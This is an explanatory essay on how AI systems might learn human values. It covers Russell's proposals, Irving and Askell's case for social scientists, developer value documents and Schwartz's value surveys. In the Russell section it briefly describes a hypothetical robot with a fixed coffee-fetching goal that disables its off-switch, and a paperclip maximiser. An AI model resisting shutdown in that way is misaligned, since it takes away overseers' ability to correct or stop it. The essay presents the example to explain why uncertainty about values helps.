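# Learning human values with the help of social science, and whether making them explicit improves people

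## The proposal to study human values so that machines can learn them

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment means making an AI system reliably act as people want or as their values require. A value, broadly, is something a person treats as worth pursuing or honouring across many situations, such as honesty or the safety of their children. A preference is narrower. It ranks one option above another in a particular choice. Nobody has written down human values completely enough for a computer to follow, so many researchers want machines to learn them from people.

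This idea is associated with two separate claims. The research claim is that AI systems must learn human values, and that computer scientists need social scientists' help to find out what these are, because the question is partly empirical. The improvement claim is that stating human values for machines could make people better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has made both, sometimes within a few sentences of each other, so they are easy to confuse. But either could be true without the other. A machine could learn human values just by watching people, which could support the research claim without improving anyone, and a person may become better by stating her values in a diary that no machine ever uses.

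### Russell's statements of the proposal

Russell starts from a gap in the way AI researchers define success. On the usual account a machine decides well if it maximises expected utility. For each action *a* open to it, the machine takes the utility *U(s)* of every possible outcome *s*, weights it by the probability *P(s | a)* that the action leads to that outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P(s | a)* · *U(s)*

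It then picks the action with the highest total. Researchers have worked hard on estimating the probabilities and finding the best action, but they have mostly taken *U* as given. Russell objected in 2015, in his answer to the website Edge's annual question to scientists and writers, that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which starts converting all the matter it can reach into them. Its decisions are idiotic even though it is superb at maximising. Russell argued that we expect a human being to learn what is desirable as well as what is true, and that AI researchers should expect the same of their machines. He wrote that this "turns moral philosophy into a key industry sector", whose output "could be quite instructive for the human race as well as for the robots".

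He also made a commercial argument in an interview the same year, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He saw no way around "a values industry" of some kind, because customers would be put off if even one or two household robots cooked the cat when the children were hungry and the fridge was empty.

The hope of improvement next turns up as a question. The slides of a 2016 talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, close with a short list of open problems. Russell asks there how the process will draw from and contribute to our understanding of ethical issues, and then: "Will it make us better people?" (The last item on the list is what exactly a firm called Values 'R Us would sell.)

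In a TED talk a year later, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell described a machine whose only objective is to realise human values, by which he meant simply "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like". The machine does not know at first what those values are, and learns about them mainly by observing human choices. This uncertainty gives it a reason to leave its off-switch alone, since a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. By contrast, a robot with a fixed order to fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is turned off.

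In the talk, Russell also asked other disciplines for help with trade-offs between people, not for surveys of what people value. He said that probably the most difficult part for an AI researcher is that there are lots of us, so the machine has to weigh many people's preferences against each other. Economists, sociologists and moral philosophers have understood that there are different ways to do this, he said, "and we are actively looking for collaboration". Elsewhere in the talk he described a job for psychologists without naming them. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, made moves that lost him a game against a computer, though he did not want to lose. To infer his wishes from his moves, a machine needs a model of how human thinking falls short.

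He ended with the hope that as machines watch all of us to learn what we really want, "we will learn to be better people."

Russell's Edge essay, written two years before the talk, describes a slightly different benefit. In the essay, the benefit comes from what philosophers work out, which the rest of us can read, whereas in the talk it comes from the process itself. That process consists of machines watching people, so nobody has to state anything. The idea that people benefit from stating their values fits better with another passage of the essay, where Russell imagines cautious machines that hold "an extended conversation with us" before they take any serious action.

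The essay also contains a difficulty for the research claim. Russell was optimistic that machines could learn human values because people have left so much evidence, in writing and on film, of what they do and what others think of it. Learning values seemed to him no harder in itself than learning how the rest of the world works. If he was right, it is unclear what social scientists would add, since a capable machine could study that evidence without them.

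### Irving and Askell's argument

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at the AI company OpenAI, defines human values roughly as "whatever it is that causes people to choose one option over another", "suitably corrected by reflection" and with differences between groups taken into account. Because the definition starts from choice, it covers a person's full set of detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. The correction by reflection excludes choices that the person would take back after thinking them over. The definition does not require the values to be right. Irving and Askell leave open whether some actions are objectively good, whatever people think of them, but point out that this sense of good is not yet available as a target for training. There are rival definitions, and a researcher's choice among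 them affects the work that follows.

They divide alignment into three subproblems:

1. Find a satisfactory definition of human values.
2. Gather data about human values in a way that fits the definition.
3. Find machine-learning algorithms that reliably learn from the data and generalise to new cases.

The algorithms they leave to other papers. The definition and the data, they hold, raise questions about people.

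Irving and Askell argue that human values are hard to capture in rules. One reason is that values are mixed up with facts. A rule that mentions gender, for example, requires a system that can recognise gender, and Buolamwini and Gebru had found commercial classifiers that misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. People also often have sound intuitions without being able to state the rule behind them, and their values vary with culture, legal system and situation. But they may still be able to judge particular cases. The proposal is therefore to ask people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the AI system to choose what the model predicts people would judge better. The system can learn about the world from books and the internet, but Irving and Askell think it should ideally treat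 this material only as information and rely on people's answers to separate the good patterns in it from the bad. They disagree here with Russell, who is optimistic about the written record.

If people answered such questions reliably, only the algorithms would be in doubt. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people do not. Their answers reflect biases, such as a bias towards their own group, and hasty thinking when they answer quickly. Some questions require knowledge that the person lacks; to say whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes both medicine and law. Others, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big for anyone to work through. And sometimes the correct answer depends on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back, and in some communities the right thing is to return at least half. An experimenter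 can find this out by asking earlier players how much one *should* return, but not by asking how much most players *do* return. The experimenter is looking for a norm, a shared expectation in a group about how its members should act, and improving the algorithm would not show which question elicits it.

In all four cases Irving and Askell still believe that a right answer exists, and they define it using reflective equilibrium, an idea from philosophy. A person is in reflective equilibrium when their principles and their judgments about cases fit together after full reflection. People reach this state, if they ever do, by revising each in light of the other. They give up a principle that condemns a plainly innocent act, and they start to doubt a judgment that no acceptable principle supports. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses a heavily idealised version, in which someone has pointed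 out all your biases, you have access to all the knowledge in the world, and you can think for as long as you like. An aligned system would act on the answer you would give under those conditions.

Nobody has met such a person, and Irving and Askell are themselves uneasy about the idea. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denied that a human being is a perfectly rational agent shut up inside an "error-prone psychological shell", and they call it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people at all. Even at equilibrium they expect disagreement to persist between individuals and between cultures. A system that comes upon such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or else wait. (They grant that waiting is not always possible, as when a driver's brakes fail and he has to swerve one way or the other.)

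Irving and Askell take these doubts as a reason to bring in social scientists, not to give up on reflective equilibrium. If humans are not simple, somebody has to study how they are complicated. The argument is good, but it supports less than the definition seems to imply, because no experiment can show what a person would say with unlimited knowledge and time. Researchers can still test whether one way of asking gives more accurate answers than another, on questions where they already know the truth. Irving and Askell say that such relative results may be enough.

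Their programme is also narrower than their title. Most of the paper concerns a single method, in which two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, and the proposed experiments, with people in all the roles, would test how good the judges are. They name useful fields ranging from experimental psychology and economics to political science and law, but they mainly want an understanding of human reasoning and skill in designing experiments. A scholar who compares what different nations value would find less to do than the title suggests. In a companion post for OpenAI, Irving and Askell announced that the company was hiring full-time social scientists for this work.

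### How current language models get their values

Developers of language models have since put a version of the plan into practice. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Human raters then compare its answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until it scores well on those predictions. Developers have also added written principles to the ratings. Askell now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is the main author of the document that describes the character Anthropic wants them to have. In that document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally favour good values and judgment over strict rules, keep a few absolute prohibitions, and try to explain the reasons for both. According to Anthropic's announcement,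 *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses the text to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. A machine therefore does some of the judging that the 2019 plan gave to people.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first issued in 2024. It contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can, and an order of authority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a very intelligent model could not work out good behaviour from a brief instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make where people disagree about ethics. Neither company claims that its models live up to the text. OpenAI published early results on how far its models adhered to the principles with the 2025 edition. In 2026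 it said that models fall short because training lags behind revisions of the text and cannot cover every situation, and because a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

These documents are a somewhat awkward precedent for the claim that such research is needed. Dozens of OpenAI's employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and the company has made many changes in response to public comment. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and expects to consult more of them, in psychology and other fields. Still, the values in both texts come mostly from people writing down what they thought a good assistant should do, not from research into what the public values. This does not make the research unnecessary, because the writers may have chosen badly and the human raters are open to all the failings that Irving and Askell listed. Reflective equilibrium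 is also now a goal for the model instead of for people. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will reach it by coming, on careful reflection, to endorse the values in the document.

### The improvement claim as a chain of four steps

*Claude's Constitution* also contains a current form of the improvement claim. AI can help people, Askell and colleagues write, to understand each other and their values and to "act well in response". The direction of help has turned round since Russell's talk. He hoped that people would improve while machines learned from them; Askell and colleagues hope that machines will assist people in improving. In neither place do the writers spell out how the improvement would come about. If stating one's values is to do the work, the most natural reconstruction has four steps:

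1. People state their values.
2. They notice conflicts, either between two of their values or between a value and something they have judged or done.
3. They revise their judgments to remove the conflict.
4. Their conduct follows the revised judgments.

Suppose a manager has to write down, for a program that screens job applications, what makes a good applicant. She writes that only ability counts. Then she looks through her old decisions and notices that she has nearly always interviewed people whom a friend recommended. She concludes that a friend's word should carry no weight. The next month a friend calls to recommend his nephew, and she has to decide whether to act on that conclusion.

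Any step can fail. She may write what sounds respectable instead of what moves her, or never look at the old decisions, or invite the nephew in anyway. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so the losses compound. If, for illustration, each step succeeds in 70% of the cases that reach it, conduct changes in about 24% of all cases (0.7⁴).

The third step rests on a further, unstated assumption. When the manager sees the conflict, she can remove it just as well by deciding that her friends are excellent judges of ability, which makes her views consistent but no better than before. The same objection applies to reflective equilibrium, since a bigot's principles and judgments may fit together perfectly. The chain leads to improvement only if people tend to give up the worse of two conflicting commitments, and whether they do is an empirical question.

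Russell's hope also depends on who "we" are. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people, who would answer questions and judge debates in millions of short interactions. Though large for an experiment, this group would be a tiny part of humanity. Everyone else could benefit only by reading the results, as in Russell's 2015 version. They would then have to notice conflicts with values that other people had stated.

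Conduct can improve without the chain. In his TED talk, Russell imagined a listener who sneaks down at night to take food from the fridge and does not want a robot to behave like him. Russell answered that the robot would not copy the behaviour but would understand the motives behind it "and maybe help you resist them". A man whom a robot keeps out of the fridge behaves better without revising any judgment, because he already knew that he should stay in bed.

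Moral improvement can mean a gain in moral judgment (the verdict a person reaches on a case), moral reasoning (how she reaches it) or conduct (what she does), and a test of one is not a test of the others. The manager might come to give far better reasons for the same hiring decisions, or reach the right verdict about nephews through muddled reasoning. Russell's remark about machines holds for people too: someone can become better at reasoning and use the skill to defend what she was going to do anyway. Irving and Askell want to know whether training makes people better judges of debates, because better judges supply better data. Success there would be a gain in judgment, even if the judges' conduct did not change.

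Judgment and reasoning are easier to measure than conduct, since a questionnaire is often enough. To measure conduct, an experimenter has to watch people do something, preferably something that requires a sacrifice. All three also need a standard of what counts as better, which is especially hard to set for judgment because people disagree about the very cases an experimenter would most like to use. Russell can hardly mean by "better people" only those who score higher on a questionnaire, so his hope depends on the fourth step.

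## Choosing what to count as a value

Researchers have to decide what counts as a value before they can collect data about human values. The social sciences offer several candidates. Economists study preferences. Psychologists study basic values, a small set of broad motives such as security or benevolence. Moral psychologists collect people's judgments about particular cases, and sociologists and anthropologists study norms.

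The choice of what to count as a value matters even for an ordinary event. A nurse is about to go home when her manager asks her to work an extra shift because a colleague is ill. She stays and misses her child's recital. What does her decision show that she values?

### Four definitions and one nurse

An economist would record that the nurse ranked the shift above the recital. This method needs only data on choices, which people make all day without having to be questioned. Choosing also means giving something up, so choices are harder to fake than survey answers. With enough of them, a researcher can estimate how much overtime pay it takes to outweigh an evening at home. But the ranking leaves out why the nurse stayed. It would be the same whether she did it for her patients, for the money or out of fear of her manager.

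Basic values need different data, usually from a questionnaire such as Shalom Schwartz's, in which people rate how important various motives are to them. The resulting profile, perhaps with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, describes the nurse over years instead of one evening, and a researcher can compare it with the profile of a teacher in another country. It also shows which motives tend to conflict, as power does with benevolence. But the profile is not firmly linked to action. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community, so both appeal to the same value. Similarly, a high score for benevolence is equally consistent with the nurse staying for her patients and leaving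 for her child.

To collect moral judgments, a researcher describes the evening to other people and asks whether the nurse did the right thing. The researcher can then change one detail at a time to see how much the answers depend on it, for example by saying that the ward had enough staff after all, that she had promised to come, or that this was the third recital she had missed. A commenter on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, suggested building a machine directly on data of this kind. It would store many past actions that people had found acceptable or unacceptable, and look for the one that best matches a proposed action. But it is hard to say what makes two cases alike. The nurse's evening resembles that of a firefighter called out to a fire, but also that of a banker who can never leave the office. Judgments about cases also come largely from onlookers who give up nothing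 themselves, and they leave out wants that are not moral, such as the nurse's wish for a quiet dinner.

Norms belong to groups, so a researcher has to find out what the nurses on the ward expect of each other and what happens to one who goes home. Several weeks of watching might show that nobody leaves before her replacement arrives, and that a nurse who does gets the worst shifts the next month. The parents at the school expect each other to turn up. Of the four definitions, only this one accounts for the nurse being caught between two sets of expectations that she did not invent. It leaves out her own opinion of them, which may be that the ward's norm mainly saves the hospital from hiring enough staff.

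Suppose that a month later an AI assistant is handling the nurse's messages, and the manager asks for another evening, the night of the school play.

| What the assistant learned from | What it does with the request |
|---|---|
| Her past choices | Accepts the shift, because she chose work over a school event last time |
| Her basic values | Mentions that she cares about both her patients and her family, and leaves the decision to her |
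| Judgments about cases | Asks whether anyone else can cover and whether she has promised to go, because people's verdicts depend on both |
| The norms of her ward | Reminds her that nurses there do not leave a shift uncovered, and drafts an apology to the school |

None of these assistants has made a mistake about its data. More data would make each one more accurate but would not make them more alike.

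### What alignment researchers have chosen

Most alignment researchers count preferences as values, often without discussing the choice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* by reading 94 papers. They started with four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citations and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Two authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it identifies whose values it is about.

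Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values. While 82% used preferences in place of values, only 9% used principles as the basis. Some 87% relied on maximising utility, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people. Only 3% described values as part of the lives of those who hold them.

Smart and colleagues argue that the field has tacitly taken its theory of value from economics. The central idea is revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they value. A researcher turns those choices into a utility function, and a machine maximises it. They argue that anyone who works this way has accepted that values belong to individuals, stay the same over time and all fit on one scale.

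Their figures should be read with some care. They chose starting papers about training from human feedback, and they acknowledge that such training inherently involves maximising utility, so a high count was almost certain. They put the average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions range from 51% to 89%, with a mean of about 70%. Agreement was high on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but close to 50% on whether it treated values as static. Researchers can also use a technique without believing the theory behind it. In one of the starting papers, OpenAI researchers wrote that they had matched a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

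An earlier review seems to contradict the claim about economics. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the papers it reviewed took their understanding of values from Schwartz, a psychologist. It also found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The review covered 172 papers, 128 of them selected from 734 results in a Scopus search for computer-science papers published up to November 2023, and 44 added from bibliographies. A single coder labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers and in the full text of 85, then grouped the labels into six themes, ranging from the motives for alignment research to how people and machines work in teams.

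The two reviews looked at different literatures. McKinlay and colleagues included a paper only if it tried to define value alignment, which would have excluded many of the papers that Smart and colleagues criticise. They also searched specifically for work on virtue ethics and on systems of many interacting agents, whereas Smart and colleagues' 2026 sample grew out of research on human feedback. Even in McKinlay and colleagues' older sample, the usual technical methods were reinforcement learning and utility functions, so a researcher can cite Schwartz and still build a system that maximises a single number.

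McKinlay and colleagues propose placing goals between general values and preferences, or rankings of options. People form goals from their values in a given context. The nurse might value care for the sick, aim to keep the ward staffed tonight, and prefer working the shift to attending the recital. An assistant that learned only her preference would have to guess her value and her goal.

### The case against preferences

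*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to every part of the dominant approach, which it calls "preferentist". On this view, people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, being rational means doing this well, and an aligned machine satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons, which involve concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or health that both describe and evaluate a thing. (Philosophers call these thick concepts.) To include these reasons, they model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. For the nurse, the shift does well on care for patients and on pay, and badly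 on being a good parent. A machine with these separate evaluations could predict that the nurse would go to the recital if another nurse turned up, which it could not do from the final ranking alone.

They also deny that people can always rank their options. A utility function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one ranks higher or they are equal. But suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equal. If they were equal, adding a small sum of money to one would make her prefer it, and it does not.

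Defenders of utility theory answer that gaps of this kind leave people open to exploitation. The nurse, for example, might prefer a front-row seat at the recital to a back-row seat but be unable to compare either with the shift. She could then trade her front-row ticket for the shift, and the shift for a back-row ticket. She would have no objection to either swap, but she would end up worse off than she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under that rule, she would refuse the back-row ticket. If they are right, gaps in a person's preferences need not be irrational, and a machine that filled them in would be making her decisions for her.

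Even complete and consistent preferences can be bad ones. A person who enjoys cruelty can follow utility theory perfectly. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including oppressive ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this worry to AI. If people form some of their preferences while using a system, their satisfaction does not show whether the system met the preferences they already had or changed them.

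Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and they think the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant, for instance, admits that it is unsure what the user wants, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and refuses to harm others. They think developers already do something close to this, because the people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people really do trade quality against cost.

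A preferentist can try to escape these objections by treating each option as a whole history, which can include a kept promise or a missed recital. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant this, but point out that far too many utility functions will then fit the same behaviour. One of them assigns the value 1 to exactly what the nurse did, so we can't use it to predict what she will do tomorrow. Their own proposal also has a problem, because people who disagree about what they want will often disagree about what a good assistant is, and somebody still has to settle that disagreement.

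### Why Russell speaks of preferences

Russell prefers the word "preferences". In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, describes an exchange with him. Gardels had written that no single conception of the good life suits everyone. Russell replied that nobody he knew in alignment research thought otherwise, and referred Gardels to a passage in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

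Russell explains there that he uses "value" in the technical sense, which is roughly utility and applies to anything "from pizza to paradise", rather than in the ordinary sense of something that helps people resolve moral dilemmas. He recommends "preferences" because it sounds less moral. He also rejects putting values into machines, since they are very hard to get exactly right and mistakes are potentially catastrophic. As in his TED talk, machines would instead have to learn what people prefer, here with a separate model for each person. This might take billions of models, but he notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. The machines would not have to solve moral dilemmas, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides and he does not consider the survival of the human race a dilemma.

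Russell means preferences about whole lives, so some of the criticism doesn't apply to him. His machine could learn little from a single evening on the ward, and the nurse may well prefer a life in which she seldom misses a recital. His claim to install no value system is weaker where people conflict. He describes a simple machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. It would reflect Americans' values when an action affects only Americans, and Chinese people's values when it affects only Chinese people. But adding up everyone's utilities is itself a disputed moral position. Russell also told Gardels that, by and large, your right to life wins "every time" over a religious belief that requires killing you. A sum cannot guarantee this, because enough fervent believers could outweigh one victim. The guarantee comes from a rule about rights that Russell has added himself.

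### Whether values can become data

In the same passage of the book, Russell quotes a critic who asked, in a 2016 Slate essay, what gave scientists like him the right to determine how machines encode human values. The essay's other main objection is that values exist in social practice, where an engineer cannot simply collect them.

The essay relies on the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued in 1990 that every community knows things that nobody can easily put into a form that computers can use. People greet someone or write a love letter without a fixed procedure, guided by a sense of how others expect it to be done. Similarly, the nurse's staying late is devotion on one ward but closer to strike-breaking on another where the staff have agreed to refuse overtime, although her recorded behaviour is identical. The essay concludes that talk of machines and human values is circular, because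 machines get whatever knowledge they have from the communities around them.

The best reply draws on the written record, in which Russell put his hopes. A system trained on enough text by and about nurses will have processed accounts of both devotion and strike-breaking. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that language models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, but doubted that the models could reason reliably with those words. Models have become much more capable since. One of the essay's own examples also supports the reply. The essay argues that a care robot in Japan can behave acceptably towards elderly people because its programmers understand Japanese society. If so, social knowledge does get into machines through the people who have it.

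The reply does not help decide whose practice the machine should follow. One question in the essay is whether a machine might learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that celebrates the Ku Klux Klan. The machine could certainly learn what the film's admirers valued. But somebody has to decide that it should not act on those values, and a better record of them would not help with that decision.

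### From what people value to what a machine should do

Even if the researchers knew every choice the nurse would make, how important each basic value is to her, what everyone thinks of her conduct and what her ward expects, they still would not know whether the assistant ought to accept the next shift. These facts all describe what somebody wants, approves of or expects. To conclude what a machine ought to do, the researchers need a further premise that no survey or experiment can supply.

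The simplest premise is that people should get what they want, which assumes that satisfying any want is good. The Duck of Minerva post questions this with the example of an app that acts as its user's best friend. The app detects that she is stressed and clears all her meetings, including those she needs to attend. The post adds that it would be far worse if the user had misanthropic preferences and the app learned to maximise them.

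Many writers therefore replace actual preferences with informed ones, the preferences a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts. Irving and Askell's appeal to reflective equilibrium is a demanding version of this. If the nurse stayed only because she wrongly believed that nobody else could cover, an assistant that followed her informed preferences would tell her that someone else could. But *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers must then apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences they observe, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. It assumes that researchers can choose how to correct preferences without also choosing the result. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes a minimum standard based on what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, such as accuracy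 instead of flattery. This assumes that people's aspirations are better than their habits, which is plausible when people aspire to accuracy but less plausible when the person is a fanatic.

Some philosophers appeal to an ideal observer, who judges with full information and without taking sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 to follow what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Such proposals assume that careful reflection would lead very different people to the same answer, or at least to answers that overlap enough to guide a machine.

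*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment (2025)* starts instead from axioms that most people accept. One is transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should prefer *a* to *c*. People sometimes break this rule through oversight, and a machine that imitated them would copy the mistake. The approach assumes that widely accepted axioms are enough to guide a machine, but transitivity is not enough, because people with opposite aims can both satisfy it.

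A moral realist holds that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers. The Duck of Minerva post leans toward this view and argues that a machine needs to understand rights and obligations well enough to refuse a user who asks it to violate them. This argument assumes that such truths exist and that the machine's builders can discover them.

Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who would base their role standards on agreement, imagine a poll in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. A majority vote would permit such a model, but a contractualist might give the copyright holders a veto. Contractualists assume that agreement under fair conditions makes a rule binding, but this leaves open who has to agree. In the nurse's case, that could include her manager, her patients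 and her child, who all have a stake in what the assistant does with the next request.

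## Measuring values by survey and comparing people and countries

Researchers usually study what a population values by surveying a sample of it. Surveys are cheap, and they reach people whose choices nobody has recorded. But the answers depend on how the questions are worded, as Irving and Askell feared with their raters, and on how each person uses the answer scale. Survey researchers have worked on these problems for decades. Much of their work on values follows Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

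### Schwartz's circle of values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the needs of groups to survive and do well. Conformity, for instance, helps people deal with each other smoothly and helps groups hold together, because both require individuals to restrain impulses that would hurt others.

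| Group | Basic values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature); benevolence (the welfare of people one often meets) |
| Conservation | Tradition (keeping the customs of one's culture or religion); conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social expectations); security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources); achievement (success by society's standards) |
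| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. People can often pursue neighbouring values through the same action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who works for personal success may well gain authority over others, so achievement is next to power. She will probably have less time to help a struggling colleague, so benevolence is on the opposite side.

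Researchers can test this arrangement by measuring how the values correlate with another trait. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together.) If the trait correlates most highly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions round the circle and be lowest on the far side. GESIS, a German social science institute, checked this with the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, which questioned 54,673 people in 29 countries. People's ratings of how religious they were had a correlation of 0.27 with tradition. As predicted, the correlations fell round the circle through benevolence (0.06), universalism (0.04) and self-direction (−0.11) to stimulation and hedonism (both −0.14), then rose through achievement (−0.10), power (−0.08), security (0.08) and conformity (0.13). Age fits the prediction less well, since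 universalism correlates more strongly with it than benevolence does, though universalism lies further from tradition.

Schwartz reports evidence for the same structure in samples from 67 nations. It is harder to establish that the ten values cover everything. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey lacked, and found no additional basic value. This was a fairly weak test, because the researchers assigned each new item to one of the ten values beforehand and then checked whether it behaved as expected.

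Whether people distinguish all ten values is more doubtful. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz describe early tests of the European Social Survey's short questionnaire in which the estimated correlations between neighbouring values were close to 1 or above it. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so such an estimate means the statistical model could not separate the two values. In GESIS's German data, power and achievement correlate at 0.98. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, several studies of the short questionnaire could identify only seven values, after merging some neighbours.

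*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives a more favourable figure. Its method places survey items on a map, with items that people answer alike close together, and all ten values were separate in 79% of 71 samples. Schwartz also holds that the circle of values is a continuum, which researchers may divide into however many parts they find useful, and he has since divided it into 19. This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens comparisons between adjacent values. The claim that Germans rate achievement above power, for example, relies on a distinction that the German answers barely support.

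### How the questionnaire works

Schwartz's older questionnaire lists abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents choose the most and least important values on the list, then rate the rest by comparison. This assumes that people have already put their values into words and can report them accurately. The Portrait Values Questionnaire assumes less, because each item describes a person and the respondent decides how similar that person is to them. One portrait for benevolence describes somebody who thinks it very important to help the people around them and wants to look after their well-being.

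The version that the European Social Survey used until recently has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. For each portrait, respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Four of the six express some likeness, because people in Schwartz's pretests used that side of the scale more. Researchers number the answers so that 6 is the closest likeness, and average them for each value.

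Two items are few for measuring a value. Researchers use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure how well the items for one value agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Across the 29 countries, GESIS found an alpha of 0.72 for achievement but only 0.40 for tradition, and in Denmark the figure for tradition was just 0.15. GESIS explains that the designers chose items to cover the breadth of each value. One tradition item is about modesty and the other is about following customs, and a person can follow customs without being modest.

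Errors of this kind partly cancel out when a researcher averages the answers of thousands of people, but not when an AI assistant is trying to learn one user's values. Schwartz's revised 57-item questionnaire is more consistent than the short one, with an average alpha of 0.77 for the ten values against 0.57, and most people finish it within eight minutes.

All of Schwartz's questionnaires deliberately leave out the situation because he wants to measure goals that hold across situations. He accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may differ from their general ones, and notes that researchers can change the instructions to ask about work or family instead. For the nurse with the extra shift, who was caught between work and family, those answers would probably be more informative than her general profile.

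### Why researchers centre the ratings

Suppose a woman rates benevolence 6 and achievement 5, and her average over all the portraits is 5.5. A man rates them 4 and 3, and his average is 3.5. Her raw scores are higher for both values, and even her score for achievement is higher than his for benevolence. She may care more about these values than he does, or she may just be quicker to see herself in any description.

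Researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's mean rating from their score for a value:

centred score = raw score − the person's mean rating

The woman gets 6 − 5.5 = +0.5 for benevolence and 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 for achievement. The man gets 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 and 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so their priorities are the same.

Uncentred scores also distort correlations. If people who give high ratings to everything also say they volunteer a lot, every value will appear to correlate with volunteering, including power. In the German data, the raw scores for benevolence and achievement correlate at 0.28, although the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle. Some of that correlation may come from how people use the scale. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating a value with something else, reasoning that attitudes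 and behaviour depend on how a person weighs opposing values against each other. It recommends raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another and for regressions that include several values at once, because these analyses already correct for differences in scale use.

Centring also discards information. A person's 21 centred ratings always add up to zero, so they cannot show that she cares more than other people about everything. Borg and Bardi point out that a person's mean rating may itself be meaningful, for example by reflecting how she presents herself, and that a researcher may want to study it instead of removing it. The loss would matter if a machine had to settle a conflict between the woman and the man, because their centred scores are identical and would be even if she really did care more about both values.

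### Whether a question means the same in two countries

Comparing two countries is riskier than comparing two people who read the same words. Researchers have to check measurement invariance, that is, whether a question works in the same way in both places. They usually assume that a person's answer to an item has three parts:

answer = *a* + *b* × (how much the person holds the value) + error

The loading, *b*, is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and the intercept, *a*, is the expected answer when the value is zero. Researchers test for invariance in stages, checking first whether the same items belong together in every country, then whether *b* is equal everywhere (metric invariance), and then whether *a* is equal too (scalar invariance). They need metric invariance to compare how strongly a value goes with, say, education in two countries, and scalar invariance to compare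 the countries' averages.

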